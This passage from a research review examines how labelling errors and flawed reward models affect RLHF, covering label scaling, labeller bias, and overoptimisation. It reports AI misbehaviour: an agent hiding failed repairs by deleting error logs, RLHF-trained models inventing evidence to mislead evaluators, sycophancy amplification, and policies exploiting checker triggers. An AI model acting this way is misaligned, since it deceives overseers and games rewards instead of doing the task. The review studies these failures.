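The project also tested giving human labellers more guidance and better tools. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Guidelines and a description of what each task called for raised it to 72.1, and access to search engines and strong language models raised it to 74.2. The first gain could be chance, because the three sets themselves produced scores up to 0.6 points apart.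 Whether giving labellers search engines and language models is better than collecting more labels depends on how much longer each judgement takes.

### How much reward can M comparisons buy?

Labels are collected to improve a policy, so the number needed to answer a question correctly is only part of the problem. Aouad and colleagues asked how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence from the starting model is at most K. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect.

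In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of responses suits any given prompt. The policy's average gain over the starting model is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller one applies. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so it earns the average reward. A policy at distance K from it can earn at most K/t + tσ²/2 more, for any positive t. Minimizing this over t gives the limit from K, which is σ√(2K).

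M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels contain no information about other responses, so choosing an uncompared one does no better than average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N) on average, so even a learner that always found the best compared response could not gain much more than σ√(2 log(2pM)).

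This argument doesn't depend on label errors, so the upper limit is the same for good and bad labels, but errors can keep a learner from reaching it. Aouad and colleagues show that a learner can come within a constant factor of the limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses and ranking each response by its share of wins. Each response takes part in many comparisons, so random errors average out. With a large enough M, noisy labels do nearly as well as clean ones.

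To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and used best-of-n to find the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve. In the noisy condition, they drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them.

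For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With noisy labels, the √log M curve still explained 95.1%.

√log M grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Multiplying it by 1.4 again would take about 63 billion comparisons. The measured reward won't necessarily rise by exactly the same factor, because the fitted curves include a constant.

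Because reward grows slowly with the number of labels, random errors can reduce it only so much. If 33.6% of labels flipped independently, 9.3 of them would be needed to match one clean label, so 300,000 would be equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones. That would lower √log M by 9%, compared with 19% for a team starting from 600 labels. By this rough calculation, a team with plenty of labels loses little reward to random errors but would have to buy several times as many labels to recover it. The actual loss from Bradley–Terry errors may be smaller, since they occur mostly on close pairs.

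The experiment is better evidence that growth is slow than that √log M is the right formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well with clean labels, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy ones, at 95.4%. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Over this range, log M doubles while √log M grows by a factor of 1.4, so the choice of formula affects predictions of the value of much larger datasets.

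The experiment also differs from the proof in how errors can cancel. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, and used each response in only one comparison. The reward model therefore had to average out errors across similar responses and prompts rather than across repeated comparisons of the same response.

Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work. Besides best-of-n, they tried giving more weight to responses with higher proxy rewards, which approximates the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods use only responses the starting model wrote, whereas training can move a policy towards outputs the starting model would almost never produce.

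## Why can systematic errors do more harm than random ones?

Systematic errors can do more harm than random ones because extra labels do not remove them, and because a policy can learn to produce outputs that labellers overrate. But a mild bias can do less harm than random errors when labels are scarce, and a bias that the policy cannot exploit often does limited damage.

### A labeller who likes length

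Suppose that the quality and length of an output are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution. The true reward is quality alone, but the labeller picks whichever output has the higher value of

quality + 0.5 × length

She makes no random mistakes, but the angle between her weights and the true ones is arctan(0.5) = 26.6°. As with the biased labeller in *ABC-Align*, the share of pairs she gets wrong is this angle divided by 180°, or 14.8%.

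Suppose one labeller likes length as well as quality, while another judges quality alone but has 14.8% of his answers flipped at random. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, about two of the second labeller's labels carry as much information as one clean label, and a learner with unlimited labels from him recovers quality exactly. The labeller who likes length teaches a reward of quality plus half of length, however many labels she gives, and that reward's correlation with quality is 1/√1.25 = 0.894.

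The length-biased labeller's individual mistakes are milder than those of the labeller who errs at random. She makes mistakes only when two outputs are fairly close in quality and the worse one is longer. The pairs she mislabels account for about 5% of the total difference in quality across all pairs, while random flips at the same rate account for 14.8%. Her bias is harmful because all her mistakes favour length.

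Selecting outputs with the biased reward then makes the outputs biased too. The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 with an accurate reward raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations. With the biased reward, it raises quality by 1.58 and length by 0.79. The quality gain is 10.6% smaller however many samples are drawn, because both features are normal and independent. Under other assumptions, strong optimisation can make the true reward fall.

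If half the labellers liked long responses and the other half disliked them just as much, their biases would cancel out over many labels, so the harm depends on the pool's average bias.

Random errors can do more harm than systematic ones when labels are limited. Suppose outputs have 1,000 independent features, including quality and length, and the learner weights each feature by its average difference between chosen and rejected outputs. The table gives the approximate correlation between the learned reward and quality.

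| Labels | Random flips (14.8% wrong) | Length bias (14.8% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 4,800 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 20,000 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.89 |

With fewer than about 4,800 labels, the learner does better with the biased labeller than with the one who makes random errors. At that stage, the learner mainly struggles to tell quality apart from 998 irrelevant features, and random flips make this harder. The biased labeller remains the better choice up to a larger number of labels when there are more features or the bias is milder.

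### How far off can the learned reward be?

The length example is a case of misspecification, where the learner assumes one model of how people choose but real people follow another. Most of the theory covers inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of from comparisons.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. Their learner observes a person's actions and picks the reward parameter θ that makes those actions most likely under its assumed model of the person. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour.

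For any dataset from a task with continuous actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, and yet the learner's estimate of θ would be badly wrong. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick from a tiny interval around the number the learner observed. Anyone who knew about this quirk would take the observation as almost conclusive evidence that θ is below 0.001, but the learner treats it as an ordinary choice. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk barely changes her overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed actions.

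The reassuring result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The result requires a unique best-fitting reward, and each action's log-probability must be strongly concave in θ, with c measuring how strongly it curves. Roughly, if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

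A similar limit is plausible for preference labels, because a comparison is a choice between two actions. However, the proof does not cover preference labels directly. It requires strong concavity for every choice, and a comparison between two outputs of equal length provides no information about the weight on length. For comparisons, the condition can hold only on average over varied pairs. Even then, the limit would not shrink as labels accumulate. In the length example, the gap between the labeller and the assumed model is constant, so the error in the reward is also constant.

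The limit can also be very loose. For a person who undervalues the future, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most

2 · A · R / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)] · |γ₁ − γ₂|

Here A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and real discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the formula gives 900, which is probably too large to be a useful guarantee.

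Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than this figure. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident people in small grid worlds and recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. In every case, a more accurate model of the person led to a more accurate inferred reward, with no sudden failures. But the learner had to infer only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not make the error that the length bias causes, which is to credit the wrong feature.

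Other work on inverse reinforcement learning is more pessimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses exactly which kinds of misspecification each standard model of behaviour is robust to. Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. This does not contradict the limit that Hong and colleagues proved, because that limit depends on concavity and a unique reward. Whether real labellers satisfy those conditions is an empirical question.

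The learner's wrong assumption about people's irrationality does more harm than the irrationality itself. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), the learner did far worse when it modeled every person as noisily rational (β = 10) than when it used the correct model of each person's irrationality. This gap was much larger than the differences among the kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she never considered the large one further away. A learner that models her as having considered both will infer that she values them about equally.

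### When no amount of data helps

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, deals with comparisons directly. A fraction α of prompts are hard, and there are two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on these prompts. In one world, labellers choose the better response to a hard prompt with probability ½ + b. In the other, they choose it with probability ½ − b. On all other prompts, they flip a coin. Gaikwad concludes that, after n comparisons, any learner loses at least

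(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4b · atanh(2b)

in the less favourable world. Here γ is not a discount factor but the reward at stake on the hard prompts. If 5% of prompts are hard and b is 0.1, this minimum falls to 0.4% of γ after 1,000 comparisons. Gaikwad also argues that a learner told which prompts are hard can find the right answer with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(αb²).

This argument has a problem when each prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Suppose A is better in the first world and B in the second. Labellers in the first world choose A with probability ½ + b. Labellers in the second choose B with probability ½ − b, so they also choose A with probability ½ + b. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can't tell which world it is in, however many labels it sees. It must lose at least half of γ in one world or the other, even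 if it knows which prompts are hard. The proof wrongly assumes that the learner can observe whether each label is correct.

So Gaikwad's formula is too optimistic for the situation he describes. The corrected argument also applies to the length example. A labeller who judges quality plus half of length gives the same answers as an unbiased labeller would if people really valued length that much. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as a careful check of a few outputs. Gaikwad proposes simulations but reports no results from them.

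### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller who sees only part of an agent's work has to guess the rest, and the agent can influence the guess. Suppose a coding agent repairs programs and the labeller sees only a short log. The log is clean if the repair worked, or if it failed and the agent deleted the error message. A labeller who reasonably assumes that a clean log means success will always prefer a hidden failure to a visible one.

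The damage is greatest on tasks the agent cannot do. On a task it sometimes completes, favouring clean logs also favours real repairs. But suppose it always fails a task and hides the failure in 5% of attempts. A reward model trained on these labels scores hidden failures above visible ones, so best-of-16 picks a hidden failure whenever the 16 attempts include one, which happens 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% of the time.

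### Did training teach language models to mislead people?

The best-known human experiment on this question is now mainly of historical interest because it used small models from 2023. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether people became worse at spotting a model's errors after it had trained on human feedback.

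In the reading task (QuALITY), a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so an evaluator reading at an ordinary speed could read perhaps a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task (APPS), ten students had ten minutes to judge a program written by DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and they could run it on their own tests.

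These evaluators did not supply the training labels. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on earlier human judgements of similar arguments and another on general human preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
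|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results can't be explained by the model failing different questions. After training, the reading models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators on the reading task were not much better than chance even before the models were trained, so they could do little to resist a persuasive argument.

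The cause of this effect is less clear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to give answers that sound right even though it cannot learn to answer correctly.

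Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, they reproduced the rise in proxy reward and the slight fall in accuracy. With full stories, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the choice of model or the other changes probably mattered too.

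They did not repeat the human study, and they did not retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, which is a much milder flaw. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either. That is true of many evaluators, but it means the experiment is evidence about reward models that lack the relevant information, not about RLHF in general.

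### Labellers who misjudge what the agent can do

A labeller may also judge a clip by what she expects the agent to do next. Suppose one clip shows a car on a short road beside a cliff and another shows it on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for an agent that will copy the route imperfectly. A labeller who overestimates the agent will choose the cliff road anyway.

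Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proved a limit on the harm done when a labeller's beliefs differ from the ideal ones, defined as those whose resulting labels produce the best final policy. If the labeller's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by at most δ, the trained policy's return falls short by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 100δ. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a policy that can match every preference separately. It does not cover neural networks, in which a wrong label in one situation can change behaviour in others.

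They also ran a simulation in a small grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes made a random move, and the simulated labeller had a belief about how often this happened. The table shows the average return after training.

| Labeller's belief about random moves | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
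| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, for which a labeller who wrongly believed it was perfect did twice as well as one who knew the truth. A wrong belief did the most harm to the perfect agent, which lost more than half its return when the labeller underestimated it. Overestimating the clumsiest agents usually did less harm. These results support the general idea, but they do not show that a correct belief is always best.

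Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs by asking participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it crash, and a third saw no video. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

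The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed attention checks, and it counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The confidence filter could have distorted the comparison if the crash video changed people's confidence. The video may also have made people more nervous about driving in general, although their written comments about the car's skills were more negative too. Dandekar and colleagues did not train an agent on these labels, so how much they would affect a policy is unknown.

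### Labellers who reward agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Labellers can cause it by preferring answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which the learned reward also favours agreement.

When labellers compare an answer that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it, their preference can be expressed as the log-odds that they choose the agreeable answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average whenever the mean of these log-odds across pairs is positive. A majority vote can give a different result. If labellers favour agreement 60% to 40% on nine pairs and correction 99% to 1% on a tenth, a majority vote favours agreement, but the mean log-odds are (9 × 0.41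 − 4.60)/10 ≈ −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

Optimisation can turn a modest preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief in a share p of its answers, and the reward for agreeing is higher by g. Ideal training with a KL penalty changes the share to

p · e^(sg) / [p · e^(sg) + 1 − p]

where s is the strength of optimisation. If labellers choose the agreeable answer 73% of the time, g is 1. A model that starts at 20% agreement then rises to 40% at s = 1 and 65% at s = 2. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs barely changes at these strengths.

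Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeable answers and 64 corrections. The agreeable answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made a model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

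This supports their account of how optimisation amplifies a flaw in the reward, but it does not show that labellers caused the flaw. A reward model that cannot distinguish true answers from false ones may score the agreeable answer higher for other reasons, such as its tone. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the same mistaken belief, but they have not tested this. Their theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so its exact percentages are not reliable forecasts.

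### Errors that a policy can exploit

Experiments with automatic checkers suggest that the harm from a systematic error depends largely on whether the policy can trigger it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They call an error exploitable if the checker wrongly accepts answers with some property and the policy can produce such answers often enough for training to reinforce that property. The table gives some of the results they collected.

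| Error | Exploited? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips on 40% of questions | No | 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% without errors |
| Weak tests that pass some wrong programs | No | Training reward inflated by 8.4 points, almost no change on new problems |
| Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes | No | Loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong, 9.8 points with 100% wrong |
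| Accepting wrong answers that begin with "Certainly" | Yes | Accuracy stuck at 64.3% |
| Accepting wrong answers that contain "python" | Yes | Accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% without errors |
| A language-model judge fooled by stock opening phrases | Yes | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |

The "Certainly" and "python" results come from controlled arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues. They found that the loss depended on how often the policy initially produced the trigger, multiplied by how much the trigger raised its reward. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A low initial error rate is therefore little reassurance, because a checker looks accurate when hardly any answers contain the trigger, until training makes the trigger common.

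Gupta and Joshi also use the type of error to reconcile the results of Plesner and colleagues with those of Zhu and Kang. Plesner and colleagues studied random errors, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes. Those labels consistently reinforced the mistakes, so the errors did not cancel out, even though no trigger was involved.

These results also suggest that bias is not always worse than noise. The weak tests were systematically wrong but did almost no harm, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped at random. In another setup, independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although some of that loss may have come from unusual training settings.

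The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and several of the central results rest on a single run. The review also leaves out most work on rewards learned from human preferences, so applying its findings to human labellers is an inference. If that inference holds, a labeller's preference for longer or more agreeable answers is dangerous because any language model can easily write more or agree more. A labeller who is wrong about one historical event will teach the policy a wrong answer about it, but the policy does not choose its prompts, so it cannot steer every conversation to that event.

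Whether a bias can be exploited also depends on how capable the policy is. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit the bias. Labels that caused no trouble with one model may therefore cause trouble with a more capable one.

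## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a flawed reward?

The true reward usually rises at first, because the proxy is right about most outputs. As optimisation continues, the policy produces more outputs that the proxy overrates, and the true reward levels off or falls. This can happen even if every label is correct, and labelling errors make it worse.

### How selection finds errors

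Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 outputs correctly and overrates the rest by 5 points. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the overrated outputs are no better or worse than the others. The average error is only 0.005 points, and the reward model ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly.

Best-of-n almost always picks an overrated output if the sample contains one.

| n | Chance that the chosen output is overrated | Average true reward of the chosen output | Same with a perfect reward model |
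|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 94% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 2.5 | 4.4 |

At n = 1,000, the average error among the chosen outputs is about 3 points, roughly 600 times the average across all outputs. The true reward recovers at very large n because the sample then contains many overrated outputs, and best-of-n picks the best of them. A real reward model would probably overrate some outputs more than others, so the true reward might never recover.

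Small errors in every score do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton work out the case in which the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. If an output's proxy reward is x points above average, its expected true reward is above average by

x · Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

If the error has half the variance of the true reward, two-thirds of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls.

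It did fall in their experiments. They think the main reason is that optimisation pushes the policy beyond the range of outputs in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any that labellers compared.

### Overoptimisation without labelling errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold reward model was a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no errors. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

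The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of K, these formulas describe the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly errors reduce the gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the earlier data. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

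The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The table uses a = 1.

| n | K | Gain if b = 0.25 | Gain if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when K is 4, which takes about 147 samples. With b = 0.5, it peaks at 0.5 when K is 1, which takes about 6 samples. A team that used the second reward model but still drew 147 samples per prompt, because that number suited the first, would gain nothing.

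For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·e^(a/b − 1). It then declines more gradually than with best-of-n, falling to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's K, compared with four times for best-of-n. The values of a and b differ between the two methods, so the slower decline does not make reinforcement learning safer at a given K. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of K, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

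One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best-of-10 answer was a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer described a tornado, and its proxy score was 0.90 but its gold score was −0.34. The best-of-30,000 answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

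### Model size, data and fresh labels

Larger proxies delayed and softened the fall. In the best-of-n formula, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In the reinforcement-learning formula, only *b* changed, and the same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The √log M law that Aouad and colleagues later proposed describes how the peak gold score grows with data, but not how the score falls after that peak.

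Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same K, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence that more capable policies are no more dangerous. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

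Their reinforcement-learning formula also implies that collecting labels in rounds helps. Splitting the same total distance d into k equal steps, and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, raises the predicted gain by b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, a single round gives a gain of 1.2, while four rounds give 4.0. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and the team did not test it.

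### What label noise adds

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels. They chose this rate because human labellers often disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Under the assumptions in the first section, however, 25% disagreement implies an error rate of only about 15%, so they flipped more labels than they needed to match human disagreement.

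Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion, and their main proxy 44 million. With correct labels, overoptimisation in best-of-n was hard to observe, even at n = 12,500. It was easy to see when a quarter of the labels were flipped, which agrees with AlpacaFarm's noise experiment.

Label noise also made reward models disagree more. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of the proxy on the same data, changing only the random seed. The variance in their scores started much higher with flipped labels than with correct ones, probably because each copy fit the contradictory labels differently.

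An ensemble uses that disagreement as a warning. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose the five copies score one output at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0, and all score another at 1.5. Averaging picks the first output, because its average is 2.02. The two more cautious rules pick the second, because the first output's lowest score is 0.8 and subtracting half the variance from its average leaves about 0.03.

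At n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model when labels were correct, and by about 75% when some were flipped. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the cautious rules did not. The 75% figure is probably so high partly because single reward models gained so little. When labels were noisy, the ensembles' outputs beat those of single reward models in only about 58% of direct comparisons.

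Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. Ensembles still did better than a single model when 35% of labels were flipped. Adding a fifth member to an ensemble usually made little difference.

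### Errors that ensembles share

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. The flipped labels in this experiment had no pattern, which makes them a favourable test for an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and found several errors that every member shared.

One study trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five random seeds for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, with five for fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n outputs beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so all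 three figures may be overstated. When a separate language model judged the outputs, ensembles again did better, but more overoptimisation was apparent in reinforcement learning.

Even with separate pretraining, training pushed the policies towards a few patterns. Answers in list form made up about 8% of the preference data but roughly half of a chatbot's outputs. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. When the team trained reward models to detect factual errors, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer opportunities for error.

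These habits did not all come from the labels in the same way. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the reward models could have learned to favour length from the labellers, as in the earlier length-bias example. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The five reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same direction once the policy moved away from the data, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

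Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, including several output layers on one shared network and small trainable add-ons called LoRA modules. Another version averages the parameters of several reward models into one. This may make the scores more reliable, but it leaves no disagreement between models to measure.

### When a KL penalty helps

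In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. Training settled at a lower K, but the gold score at any given K was no better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore helps a team that would otherwise train past the peak, but the team still has to guess where the peak is. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The theory is more encouraging when the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error. As in the sycophancy example, ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by e^(s × proxy reward), apart from rescaling, where s, the strength of optimisation, increases as the penalty gets weaker. This multiplier is the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the true reward rises with s exactly as it would without the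 error, although the error accounts for some of the K. This result does not hold for best-of-n, which is why the rare independent errors in the first table could lower the true reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the protection disappears when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could copy the starting model 99% of the time and write outputs with errors above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This would raise its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a K of only 0.15. If it instead wrote outputs with errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 outputs, the proxy reward would still rise by at least 10, and K would fall to 0.0024. The true reward barely changes in either case, because nearly all the outputs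 are the same as before.

If the reward error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50. A KL penalty can prevent that, but it cannot prevent a policy from exploiting an enormous error that it can reach with almost no KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal, although one test with random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best result 1% of the time would have required about 13 units of K and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the error is light-tailed.

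If tails are light, something else must explain the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true reward. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 for outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1, and the error is always zero for the rest. Almost all the highest proxy scores then belong to these middling outputs. They say the true reward of the selected outputs tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually tends to 1, because outputs near the top of the middling range need a smaller error to reach a high proxy score. Either way, stronger selection never finds the excellent outputs.

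Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case, because no single output can then receive an enormous reward. But the cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Proxies that are good only on average

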